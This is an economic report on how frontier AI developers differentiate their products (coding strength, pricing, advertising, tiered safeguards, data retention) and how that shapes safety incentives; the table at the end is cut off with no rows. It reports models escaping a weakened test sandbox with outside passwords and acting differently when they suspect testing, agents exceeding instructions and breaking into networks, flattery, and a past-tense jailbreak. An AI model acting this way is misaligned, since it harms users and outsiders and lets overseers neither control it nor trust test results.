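# Product differentiation among AI developers and its effect on safety incentives

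## What do AI developers compete over, and what counts as safety?

In economics, product differentiation means differences between competing products that lead buyers to see them as imperfect substitutes. Among companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, the differences include how capable a model is, what it costs, how it writes, where people can use it and which requests it refuses. Refusals count because a safeguard changes what the customer gets. Whether such differences make safe systems more or less profitable to build depends partly on how the market works and on whom the safety protects.

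This report is mainly about frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They include established technology firms such as Google and younger ones such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), an economic study of the consumer market, also covers Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek. All of them build large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and produce answers by making that prediction repeatedly. *Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj) illustrates the difference between a model and a product with GPT-4, a model, and ChatGPT, the application people use to ask it questions. A developer can therefore sell one model in several ways.

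### What the companies sell

Most people use these models through a chat service, which usually has a free version and a paid monthly subscription. Few users pay (about 5 per cent of ChatGPT's users subscribe, according to a 2025 press report that Caoui cites), so companies in this part of the market compete more for people's time and habits than for their money.

Developers also sell seats to businesses, which buy access for their staff. In *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, Rijo (2026) puts the average for users of Anthropic's Claude Enterprise who do not write code at under $75 a month.

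Developers also sell metered access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A travel agency's website, for example, can send a traveller's question to a model through an API and display the answer, without the traveller opening a chatbot. The developer charges by the token, a unit of text that is typically a word or part of a word. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, points out that a fee per token makes each additional unit of a customer's output more expensive, so the customer produces less and uses the model less, whereas a flat fee does not affect those choices.

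Anthropic's accounts show one mix of these products. The company filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that most of its $16.29 billion revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay per use. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, and the five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue. Consumers matter for more than their subscriptions, because how a chatbot treats them can help win corporate contracts. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic telling investors that people who like Claude at home go on to press for it at work.

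### Better products and merely different ones

Economists distinguish between vertical and horizontal product differentiation. Differentiation is vertical when all buyers would rank the products the same way at equal prices. Programming skill is an example, because a software team choosing between two equally priced models has no reason to pick the one that produces working code less often. Differentiation is horizontal when buyers would rank the products differently at equal prices. Tone is an example, because some people want a warm, talkative assistant and others want a curt one.

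Real models combine both kinds of difference. Caoui analysed votes from LMArena, a public website where users compare answers from two unnamed models. Higher scores on coding tests were associated with more votes on mathematics and coding tasks, but fewer on writing and casual conversation. Coding skill is a vertical difference among people who want code, but the training that produces it may make a model worse at other tasks.

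Product differentiation protects profits by weakening price competition. Suppose two companies sell models that customers can't tell apart. Each model costs $2 per million tokens to run, and both companies charge $5. Either could take the whole market by charging $4.90. The other would respond with $4.80, and the cuts would stop only near $2, below which every sale loses money. Now suppose many customers like one of the models enough to pay 50 cents more for it. A rival that undercuts it by ten cents wins few of those customers and loses ten cents on every sale it already had, so the cut no longer pays and prices stay above cost.

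Tsoy's model puts a number on this likeness. He writes γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for the substitutability of the goods, that is, how readily buyers replace one with another; a higher γ means more similar goods and fiercer competition. The firms in his model are businesses that build on somebody else's AI, not frontier developers, but the arithmetic carries over. If *m* such firms have the same unit cost *c*, his solution implies that each earns a margin over cost of

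(1 − *c*) / (2 + γ(*m* − 1)),

in units where 1 is the most that a consumer would pay for a first unit. With five firms and a cost of 0.4, the margin is 0.25 when γ is 0.1 and about 0.11 when γ is 0.9. It does not fall all the way to zero because Tsoy's firms commit to quantities and do not undercut each other's prices directly.

Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors that the differences among advanced models may narrow. The article also cites data from the research firm Morningstar indicating that the price of processing text with AI has fallen by 97 per cent since the end of 2024. This does not necessarily mean that margins have shrunk, because the cost of running a model of a given quality may have fallen too.

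### Whose safety?

Some kinds of safety are qualities on which products can differ. User-facing safety is safety that benefits the buyer or user, such as privacy, reliability and the absence of harmful advice. A company can in principle sell it as a carmaker sells good brakes. In Tsoy's illustration, travel agencies give their customers a chatbot that offers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. This damages the agencies' reputations, so they will pay the developer for further safety training or do it themselves. Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors of this kind and excludes catastrophic risks.

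External safety is safety that benefits third parties, such as protection against cyberattacks, biological misuse or loss of human control over AI systems. This benefit is an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is left out of the price. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that lets someone create intimate images of a person without consent. The victim, rather than the developer or the customer, bears the psychological and social harm. The report concludes that companies may have too little incentive to reduce such harms.

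People who argue about AI and competition often talk past each other because they use "safety" both for protecting a product's buyers and for protecting its developer or the wider world. Dafoe (2020) argued in *AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that intense competition pushes decision-makers to cut corners on safety. (Dafoe has since become director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, according to 80,000 Hours.) A reader objected that buyers of cars and baby products pay extra for safety and that companies advertise it. Dafoe replied that he meant the safety of the developer, and maybe of the world, "not of a consumer who decides which product to buy". He added that competition already encourages safety where it helps a company win, and that he was worried about the safety that does nothing for performance.

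They also disagreed about the cause. The reader attributed the whole problem to externalities and thought that an AI that endangered only its makers and their customers would not be much of a problem. Dafoe agreed that externalities make a race much worse but thought that a close race could do damage without them, because a company may rationally accept more danger to itself to keep up. Danger to the developer itself is not an externality, because its owners bear the harm, but protection from that danger is not something customers buy either.

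A company can legally commit to considering the interests of outsiders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a stated public purpose. This obligation gives directors a reason to spend on external safety without giving customers a reason to pay for it.

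### Five cases

Privacy is mostly user-facing. If someone types their medical history into a chatbot, a leak would hurt them. But users also paste in other people's letters, contracts and test results, and those people never chose the product.

The harm from false answers also falls first on the person who relies on them. It extends to other people when that person is a doctor with patients or a journalist with readers.

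Flattery harms mainly the user, who may well enjoy it. In Caoui's data, people consistently preferred responses with a positive tone, a category that includes praise for the user's question. People who like praise don't necessarily want bad advice, but a company that trains its model to please them may end up supplying both. Protection from flattery is therefore a form of user-facing safety that users may reject. Flattery can also harm a family or workplace if the model has encouraged someone's delusion.

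Help with a cyberattack is the clearest case of external harm, because the attacker is the customer and a refusal makes the product worse for him. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company's prospectus named cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons as possible misuses. Turning bad customers away loses sales. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service. Mint thinks these probably include rival laboratories that train their models on Claude's answers, so the figure does not measure revenue from attackers. A hospital that uses the same model gains when the model refuses to help hackers, but it would gain just as much if it bought from another developer, so it has little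 reason to pay for the refusal.

The hardest case to classify is an agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating software itself, when it exceeds its instructions. Mint quotes the first risk factor in Anthropic's prospectus, which concerns harmful actions that no user or third party directed. An agent told to tidy a folder might delete the company's records, which harms the buyer, while one told to test the company's defences might break into a stranger's network, which harms an outsider. The same fault may cause both, in which case a developer who fixes it for paying customers also protects outsiders. How far outsiders benefit depends on what customers notice, and a customer whose task was finished on time may never hear about the break-in.

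### What a buyer can see

A buyer can look up a model's price and judge its tone in five minutes, but its safety is much harder to inspect. A false answer reads as fluently as a true one, and the screen doesn't show where a conversation is stored or who can open it.

Published tests give buyers limited help in judging safety. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of the more reliable models, so a buyer who compared the scores would have missed the change. External safeguards raise a similar difficulty, since researchers have bypassed some of them simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Developers know more than buyers about problems that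 arose in training and the results of internal tests, and they do not disclose much of this information. But developers' knowledge is also incomplete, and The New Republic quotes Anthropic's admission that some capabilities may be discovered only after a model is in use.

Buyers learn only some things about an AI product by using it. A programmer quickly finds out when code does not run, but a patient who followed bad advice may never trace the harm to its source, and a leak of private data can stay hidden for years. Buyers learn least about external safety, because the harm happens to other people, and when a safeguard prevents an attack there is nothing to see.

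### Two hypotheses

On one view, differentiation reduces the competitive pressure on developers. A company whose customers would not leave for a slightly cheaper or newer rival keeps a profit margin, part of which it can spend on safety, and it can delay a model for more testing without losing them. Safety may itself become the selling point. If hospitals and banks choose the more careful supplier, others that want their business will have to become more careful too.

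On the opposite view, differentiation gives companies more ways to win customers, including by weakening safeguards. One company attracts users with a model that writes better code, another with a model that refuses less, flatters more or acts without asking permission. Competitors that lose users to the second company then have a reason to weaken their own safeguards.

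## How do developers make their products different?

An AI developer can set its product apart by the model's strengths, price and conversational style, where people come across it, whether they can download it and who pays for it. Since the summer of 2026, developers have also offered different levels of safeguards to different customers. Rivals can copy some of these differences within weeks but can hardly copy others. A difference that disappears in a month does little to protect the profit margin that might pay for extra safety work.

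### Capability

After a model has learned to predict text, its developer post-trains it by setting it tasks and adjusting it towards the responses that score well. Coding suits post-training because a computer can check code by running it, so the developer can set many exercises without paying people to mark them.

Anthropic has made coding its speciality. Claude Code, its tool for writing and editing software, passed $1 billion in revenue six months after its public launch, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Unveils Latest AI Model As OpenAI Rivalry Intensifies*. OpenAI was meanwhile building the larger consumer business. *Anthropic发新模型，OpenAI同日预告新品将安全优先* (2026), from the Chinese financial news outlet 第一财经, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has admitted that the company wanted to push into coding but missed the opportunity because it had other priorities. He added that falling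 behind at any one stage is not a catastrophe, because a company can catch up with a better model.

Recent scores support him. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* compares models on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of coding agents. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, scores 32.4 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released days later, scores 42.8 per cent, and Fable 5.2, released in November, scores 49.1 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 41.1 per cent, behind both Astra and Fable 5.2, but beats them on a test of business workflows. Anthropic chose the tests, so the comparison may favour its own models, but even on its figures the lead in coding changed hands within ten weeks.

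A developer can also specialise by limiting some of a model's skills. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, while training Fable 5.2, Anthropic limited the model's gains in some skills that could speed up AI research, such as improving language model architecture. The company says this did not affect coding. If so, most customers will never notice, and Anthropic will lose sales mainly among people who build AI.

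### Price

Developers lower prices by making models cheaper to run or by accepting a smaller profit margin. In June, Anthropic priced Fable 5 at less than half the price of its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview. Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than Fable 5, at $8 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and $40 per million output tokens (the text the model writes). Customers can also pay Anthropic double to get answers up to two and a half times faster.

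The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task, because some models write much more than others. Anthropic estimated in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) that typical work would cost 25 per cent less than with Fable 5. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose figures 第一财经 reports, found that the new model cost 20 per cent more per task at its highest setting, because it produced 1.7 times as many output tokens. Both figures can be right, because the price cut applied to text that the model had already processed and stored, which most helped customers whose programs repeatedly send the same long documents.

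In the Toulouse School of Economics article *How should AI be priced?* (2026), the economist Alex Smolin explains that a company selling subscriptions can't see how much a subscriber values each task, but it can offer a menu of usage allowances and let heavy users identify themselves by choosing the large ones. Anthropic's plans, from $20 to $200 a month, fitted this pattern in March, when every paying subscriber had access to the same family of models. OpenAI varied capability as well, keeping its advanced reasoning for the $200 plan. By September Anthropic had moved closer to OpenAI's approach by requiring subscribers on the $20 plan to buy separate credits to use Fable 5.1, according to BGR's *Claude Fable 5.1 Vs Claude Mythos 5.1*.

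Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all charged a plain price per token for API access, without volume discounts. Smolin's theory associates such pricing with a seller that puts growth ahead of short-term profit.

### Distribution

Microsoft and Google can reach customers who were not looking for an AI model. Forbes India described in January 2026 how Microsoft has put its assistant, Copilot, into Windows, Teams and its office programs, so a company that already pays for them can add AI without taking on a new supplier. Copilot can also draw on the company's documents and meetings, which a separate chatbot would not have. Microsoft can therefore sell a different product even though Copilot relies on OpenAI's models.

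Google has built Gemini into Search, Gmail, Docs and Android, and sells it together with online storage and a YouTube subscription. xAI has put its chatbot, Grok, in the social network X, and Meta has put an assistant in WhatsApp and Instagram. Anthropic owns no comparable products, and sells Claude directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Two of those companies have their own assistants to promote.

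### Open weights

DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Mistral release open weights, which means they publish a model's trained parameters so that others can run and modify the model. A customer can run it on its own computers and keep its data in-house, without paying the developer for each token. The developer gives up those fees in the hope that many people will use the model, and it may earn money from hosting and support instead.

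Meta had another reason to give models away, because it makes its money from advertising on its social networks and gains if AI becomes cheap. It released Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters under its own licence. It now keeps its leading models closed, though it still publishes the weights of some of its other models.

Open models affect the price of closed ones. In Smolin's account, people who place a low value on AI switch to the cheap open model, while those who value it most stay with the premium one. The closed model's seller then does best by cutting prices for the customers in between, who might otherwise leave or split their work between suppliers.

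Open weights are a drawback for external safety because anyone who downloads the model can train it to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't take it back. The model runs on someone else's machine, which gives the customer privacy but also keeps the developer from seeing how it is used.

### Tone and personality

Developers set a model's manner in post-training. They decide what character they want, collect or generate conversations that show it, and train the model to favour responses that fit. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution for this purpose. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* describes the document as a guide to how the company trains the model.

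Anushree Verma, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Forbes India that this emphasis on principles gives Claude a competitive edge, and the magazine says it appeals to cautious companies and policymakers. Neither gives sales figures to support this. Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, has chosen a different style, giving short answers with links to their sources. Tone is probably one of the easier qualities to copy, since a rival can change its own without building a new model.

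### The dispute over advertising

Chatbot developers can charge users, advertisers, or both. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), adults in the United States would see ads in the free version and in Go, an $8-a-month subscription, while more expensive plans would stay ad-free. OpenAI argued that ad revenue would let more people use ChatGPT without paying or with fewer limits.

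The ads would appear below the answer and be clearly labelled. Someone who asked for Mexican recipes, for example, might see an ad for hot sauce. OpenAI promised that advertisers would neither influence answers nor see conversations, and that it would not try to maximise the time people spent in ChatGPT. It also ruled out ads near health and politics, and ads for users it believed to be under 18.

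Anthropic turned the announcement into a selling point. In February it launched a Super Bowl campaign with spots called "Betrayal", "Deception", "Treachery" and "Violation", and the tagline "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* points out that Microsoft's Copilot already had ads.

Anthropic also publicly pledged that users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations and that advertisers would not influence Claude's responses. It argued that if a user mentioned trouble sleeping, an assistant without advertisers would explore possible causes such as stress or habits, while one with advertisers would also have a reason to consider whether it could sell something. Anthropic thought that even ads kept separate from the answers would do harm, because they would reward the company for keeping people talking. It conceded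 that other companies might reasonably decide otherwise, and said it would explain its reasons if it ever had to revisit the choice.

OpenAI's promise about time spent directly answers Anthropic's objection. They still disagree about whether a company can keep such a promise once a large business depends on ads. Anthropic argued that advertising tends to spread as companies build it into their revenue targets.

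OpenAI has expanded advertising in ChatGPT. Its pilot reached $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks, and the figure was $1 billion by August, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads Worldwide*. In October OpenAI extended ads to 26 more countries, for a total of 89, and Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* puts the number of advertisers so far at more than 100,000. OpenAI has also begun testing agents sponsored by businesses and announced picture ads that will appear alongside ChatGPT's image generator.

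OpenAI has not withdrawn its promises about ads. Subscriptions above Go remain ad-free, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* reports that the company has again said ads do not influence answers. In March, OpenAI (2026) said the pilot had not affected its measures of consumer trust, though it chose and collected those measures itself.

The temptation to break the promises may still be weak. Ads brought in only about 2.5 per cent of OpenAI's revenue in August, according to an estimate in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*. But an analyst at the research firm Emarketer told Reuters' *Werbegeschäft von OpenAI wächst* that OpenAI might miss its target of $2.5 billion for the year. A shortfall would give the company a stronger reason to show more ads or make them harder to ignore.

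Anthropic has so far kept its pledge to refuse advertisers, and has given up fairly little money by doing so. Most of its revenue comes from businesses, so it loses less than a company with hundreds of millions of free users would.

### Safeguards as part of the product

In June 2026 Anthropic began selling one model in two editions. Anyone with a suitable plan could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas, went to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure operators. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), Fable's safeguards use classifiers, which are programs that sort requests into types. They detect questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to train another model on Claude's answers (distillation). When a classifier detects such a request, the less capable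 Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said this happened in under 5 per cent of sessions.

The November versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, keep the division and cost the same as each other, so Anthropic does not use price to limit access to Mythos. Security teams and life scientists have to apply to a verification programme and satisfy Anthropic that their work is legitimate. Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos without joining a programme, but only through Claude Security, a tool that scans code for weaknesses.

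For these customers, the edition with fewer safeguards is the better product. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of the 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in Anthropic's test. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as much as the previous Mythos. Tiered access lets Anthropic sell this capability to defenders without selling it to attackers, if its checks can tell them apart.

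Customers without access to Mythos notice the safeguards mostly when the safeguards block their harmless requests, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to make them more precise. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the protection is as robust as before. The drop doesn't confirm this, because a more lenient classifier would also block fewer requests.

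Some safety is harder to sell in tiers because it is part of how the model itself behaves. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off test environment), where most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. However, the 5.2 models also said they suspected they were being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic admits that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

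OpenAI has also used tiers, announcing in September that only a small group of testers would have access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions. Astra was the first model that OpenAI judged able to find unknown weaknesses and devise attacks on several protected systems without a person directing each step.

### Privacy against monitoring

Classifiers that examine one request at a time can miss an attacker who splits the work across several requests. The attacker might ask for one harmless-looking piece of code on Monday and another from a second account on Thursday. To connect the two, the developer has to keep requests for a while. But many banks, hospitals and law firms had insisted on zero data retention, under which the developer analyses prompts and responses and then discards them.

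Anthropic chose to monitor the use of Fable and Mythos, and from June it kept all customer inputs and the models' outputs for 30 days. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes the company's warning that the rule might "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Regulated customers understood the purpose, but many could not use the models. They would have had to notify their own clients and rewrite contracts, and some operate under strict rules about who may read privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports.

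In August, OpenAI announced zero data retention for eligible customers of its advanced models, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Less than a month later, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. It began introducing an early version in late November.

The customer still has to keep its prompts and responses for 30 days, but in its own cloud storage and under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software periodically scans the stored data for signs of a sophisticated attack or a stolen password. If it finds any, the customer receives an alert with details of the conversation and decides what to do. Anthropic also receives an alert, but its staff can't open or review the data. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*,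 the company doesn't charge for this, though the customer pays its cloud provider for the storage.

This arrangement works best when the customer is the victim. If a thief steals a bank's password, the bank will want to shut him out. It works less well if the bank's own agent strays into someone else's network, because the bank then has to investigate harm done to someone else. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) also notes that customers must now find people to handle the alerts. An attacker who uses several companies' accounts would leave only part of the pattern in each company's storage, which may make the attack harder to recognise.

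As an interim concession, Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention from September until the new system was ready for them. These customers went without the longer-term monitoring that Anthropic had introduced in June because it thought shorter checks were insufficient. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi lists the retention rule, some unpopular models and the strength of Astra among the reasons Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45 per cent that quarter, so the rule at most slowed its growth.

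OpenAI is testing a still more private option called private inference, which would hide customers' prompts from OpenAI even while its model was processing them. Rivals are thus competing to see less of what their customers do, and each step in that direction leaves the developer with fewer ways to notice misuse.

### What rivals copy and what lasts

A rival's offer can quickly undo a difference, as the retention rule shows. Anthropic had its own privacy option on the way within a month of OpenAI's. Features and prices converge in much the same way. All the leading companies have a chatbot, and coding agents have followed. In September, Google was reportedly working on a stronger coding model to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to TSE, the price of GPT-4's level of ability fell by around 90 per cent in its first 16 months on the market.

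Companies can copy each other's models more directly through distillation. Anthropic says that this happens on an industrial scale and can reproduce Claude's capabilities without its safeguards. If so, imitation spreads capabilities faster than safeguards. Anthropic reports that stronger defences in Fable 5.2 cut the data that distillers collected by 90 to 99 per cent.

The differences that have lasted lie mostly outside the models. Google still has Android and Search, and Microsoft still has its widely used office software. OpenAI has a huge consumer audience, while Anthropic sells mainly to programmers and companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have disagreed over advertising since February because they have different customers. DeepSeek and Mistral still release their models openly, but Meta no longer does so as its main strategy. Separate levels of safeguard are too new to judge, although two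 of the largest developers already use them.

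## How easily do buyers switch from one model to another?

A company that copies a rival's feature gains sales only if the rival's customers are willing to switch. For a programmer, switching can be as simple as changing a model's name in one line of code. A business has more to redo if its staff have learned one assistant or its engineers have tuned their software to one model. The best evidence on how many buyers switch comes from a marketplace for programmers, a website where people vote on answers, and a company that handles business payments. None of them records which chatbots ordinary consumers use day to day.

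### A marketplace built for switching

OpenRouter gives programmers access to hundreds of models through one standard interface and charges a fee of about 5 per cent. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter's public web pages on each model's price and the number of tokens it processed each day in 2025. It also uses records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, that show which models individual firms used between July 2023 and June 2025.

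OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, put its share of the market for running trained models at just under 1 per cent. Young technology companies are overrepresented among its customers, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent usage. But switching is easier on OpenRouter than almost anywhere else, so if its customers stay loyal, customers elsewhere are probably at least as loyal.

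Demirer and colleagues compared the models' prices with their scores on an index from Artificial Analysis that combines eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. At the same score, a model with open weights cost about 87 per cent less than a closed one (rounded to 90 in the paper). If a closed model cost $3 per million tokens, an open model with the same score would cost about 40 cents.

If buyers cared only about price and test scores, open models would have taken most of the market. Their share of OpenRouter's tokens was about 25 per cent in January 2025, rose to 45 per cent in August and fell back to 25 per cent by December. The paper's introduction describes the share as consistently below 30 per cent, which the August figure contradicts. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), co-written by several OpenRouter employees with access to the company's internal records,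 puts the share at about a third in late 2025.

Demirer and colleagues suggest two reasons why so many customers pay more for closed models. The tests may miss real differences in ability, or customers may value open models less because of weaker reputations, worries about privacy or less customer support. The usage data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Prices for closed models were also steadier. Weighted by usage, they changed in 0.9 per cent of weeks, compared with 10.5 per cent for open models. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at almost the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although much cheaper models with similar scores were available. It could hardly have done that if its customers had seen those models as equivalents.

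Many customers didn't want the most capable model. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7 on the index, but about 90% of tokens went to models that scored roughly 0.6 or less. People used stronger models for programming (average score 0.51) than for translation (0.32). A company that releases a new leading model is therefore competing for only part of the market, though programming is a large part.

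### How much a price cut attracts

Economists measure how customers respond to price by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. It is high when customers readily switch. Suppose a company sells 100 million tokens a day at $1 per million, earning $100, then cuts its price to 90 cents. With an elasticity of 0.5, its sales rise to about 105 million tokens and its revenue falls to $95. With an elasticity of 5, it sells about 169 million tokens and earns $152.

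Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 1.11. At that elasticity, the company in the example would sell about 112 million tokens and earn $101, so the price cut would barely raise its revenue.

This figure comes from comparing companies that host the same open model at different prices and speeds. A comparison across all models would have been misleading, because better models cost more and also attract more users. Without an adjustment for model quality, the estimate was only 0.55.

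The 1.11 figure therefore measures how readily programmers switch between hosts of the same model, but does not directly measure how readily they would switch from Claude to Gemini. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for many customers, partly based on price, so some of the switching between hosts is automatic.

The estimate covers day-to-day price changes, and buyers probably respond more over several months. In standard theory, a seller that permanently faced an elasticity of 1.11 would maximise its profit by charging about ten times its cost. That is hard to believe of hosts that sell identical models and in some cases have more than 20 competitors. Demirer and colleagues call the estimate preliminary. Their 2026 version for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* uses OpenRouter data alone, and its abstract no longer mentions elasticity.

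### Who loses when a new model arrives

New releases give better evidence of switching between developers. If customers see two models as close substitutes, usage of one should drop when the other comes out. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) looked for such drops on OpenRouter in early 2025. He and his co-authors later extended the work to more releases.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, usage of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell by nearly as much as usage of the new model rose. Usage of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Claude 4 Sonnet also took most of its early usage from Claude 3.7, although many customers kept using the older model.

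At first, other companies' successful releases took little usage from existing models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, soon overtook its competitors without a visible fall in their usage. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained a huge share within a week of its release in August 2025, helped by a coding app that offered it free. But usage of Claude 4 Sonnet, then perhaps the leading coding model, continued on its previous trend. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer to taking customers from other models, as usage of Claude 3.7 and a DeepSeek model levelled off while its own grew.

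These patterns suggest that few existing customers leave right away, but they are weaker evidence about competition for new work. OpenRouter's daily traffic grew from about 50 billion tokens in January 2025 to more than 250 billion in April. In a market growing that fast, a company can lose many potential customers to a rival even if its own usage doesn't fall. After the release of Grok Code Fast 1, for example, Google's and Anthropic's shares of traffic fell even though usage of the leading models held up. Comparing usage before and after a release also can't rule out other causes, such as a popular app joining OpenRouter in the same week.

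Fradkin noticed that programmers on OpenRouter kept using Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini was cheaper and scored higher on a coding test. Claude cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4 per cent without its extended reasoning mode, while Gemini cost $1.25 and scored 72.9 per cent.

He suggests that Claude may have strengths that tests miss, that customers may trust the brand, or that coding tools may work better with Claude. How secure Anthropic's position is depends on the reason. A competitor could win over customers who stay for quality by building a model that they find better to work with, but customers who stay because of their tools might also have to replace those tools to switch.

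### What people choose when they can't see the name

Caoui used blind votes on LMArena to estimate how much people value different features of an answer. Because the votes are blind, brand and habit can't affect them.

His method assumes that each answer has some value to the voter and that the better answer usually wins, though not always. In the simplest version of such a model, the probability that a voter picks answer A is

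1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)),

where *d* is the value of A minus the value of B. If the two are equally good, A wins half the time. If A is better by one unit, it wins about 73 per cent of the time. Caoui then looked for the features that best explain the votes, such as length, tone, formatting and the model's test scores. If answers with tables win more often than otherwise similar answers without them, the model gives tables a positive value.

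People don't want tables in every answer, so he let the value of each feature depend on the request. Complex language, for example, helped answers to mathematics questions but usually hurt answers that gave practical guidance. To value a whole chatbot, he averaged over a mix of requests like the ones people send to ChatGPT.

The companies' models differed in ways that test scores don't capture. OpenAI's answers became easier to read over time, while Anthropic's became more complex. OpenAI's and Google's models grew more assertive, while Anthropic's changed little. Voters strongly disliked tentative answers, which gives developers a reason to make models sound confident. Formatting such as bold text and lists helped most when people wanted information or practical advice.

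Caoui also estimated how much consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, grew between July 2024 and July 2025. It rose by 38 per cent if people chose the best model for each request and by 54 per cent if they stayed with one company. Another study estimated that the average American user got $98 of value a month in 2024, which would make the gain about $37 to $53 a month.

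Greater model intelligence accounted for 61 per cent of the average user's gain, and the rest came from answers that better suited people's tastes. Intelligence here covers test scores, reasoning and the amount of text a model can handle at once. It accounted for 71 per cent of the gain in coding but just over half in practical guidance. A company that falls behind in capability can therefore still compete on style in everyday conversation. Some users care enough about style that OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after releasing the more capable GPT-5.

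Votes on single answers are a poor measure of safety, because voters find safety as hard to judge as buyers do and see even less of the model's behaviour. A voter can't tell from one answer whether the model would encourage a delusion over several weeks. If the model refuses a request, the voter sees only a less useful answer. The 61 per cent is therefore a share of only the benefits that people can recognise on the screen, and a model could do well in these votes while becoming more dangerous.

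### Paying for two suppliers

A business can also add a new model without giving up its old one. Using several providers' models at once is called multi-homing. In the Azure data, the share of firms that used only one model in a given month fell from over 75 per cent in mid-2023 to just over half in mid-2025. Most of the firms that used several models still relied on one for over 90 per cent of their usage. Demirer and colleagues conclude that these firms were mostly experimenting.

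Azure is a poor place to study switching between developers, because OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used there at the time. A firm that moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would count as using several models for a while, even though it had not changed developers.

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment to businesses, has better data on this. Each month it publishes the share of its American customers that pay for AI and the shares that pay particular developers. In April 2026, more of them paid Anthropic than OpenAI for the first time, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). A year earlier, about 32 per cent had paid OpenAI and fewer than 8 per cent had paid Anthropic, according to VentureBeat (2026).

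| Share of Ramp's business customers paying for AI | January 2026 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
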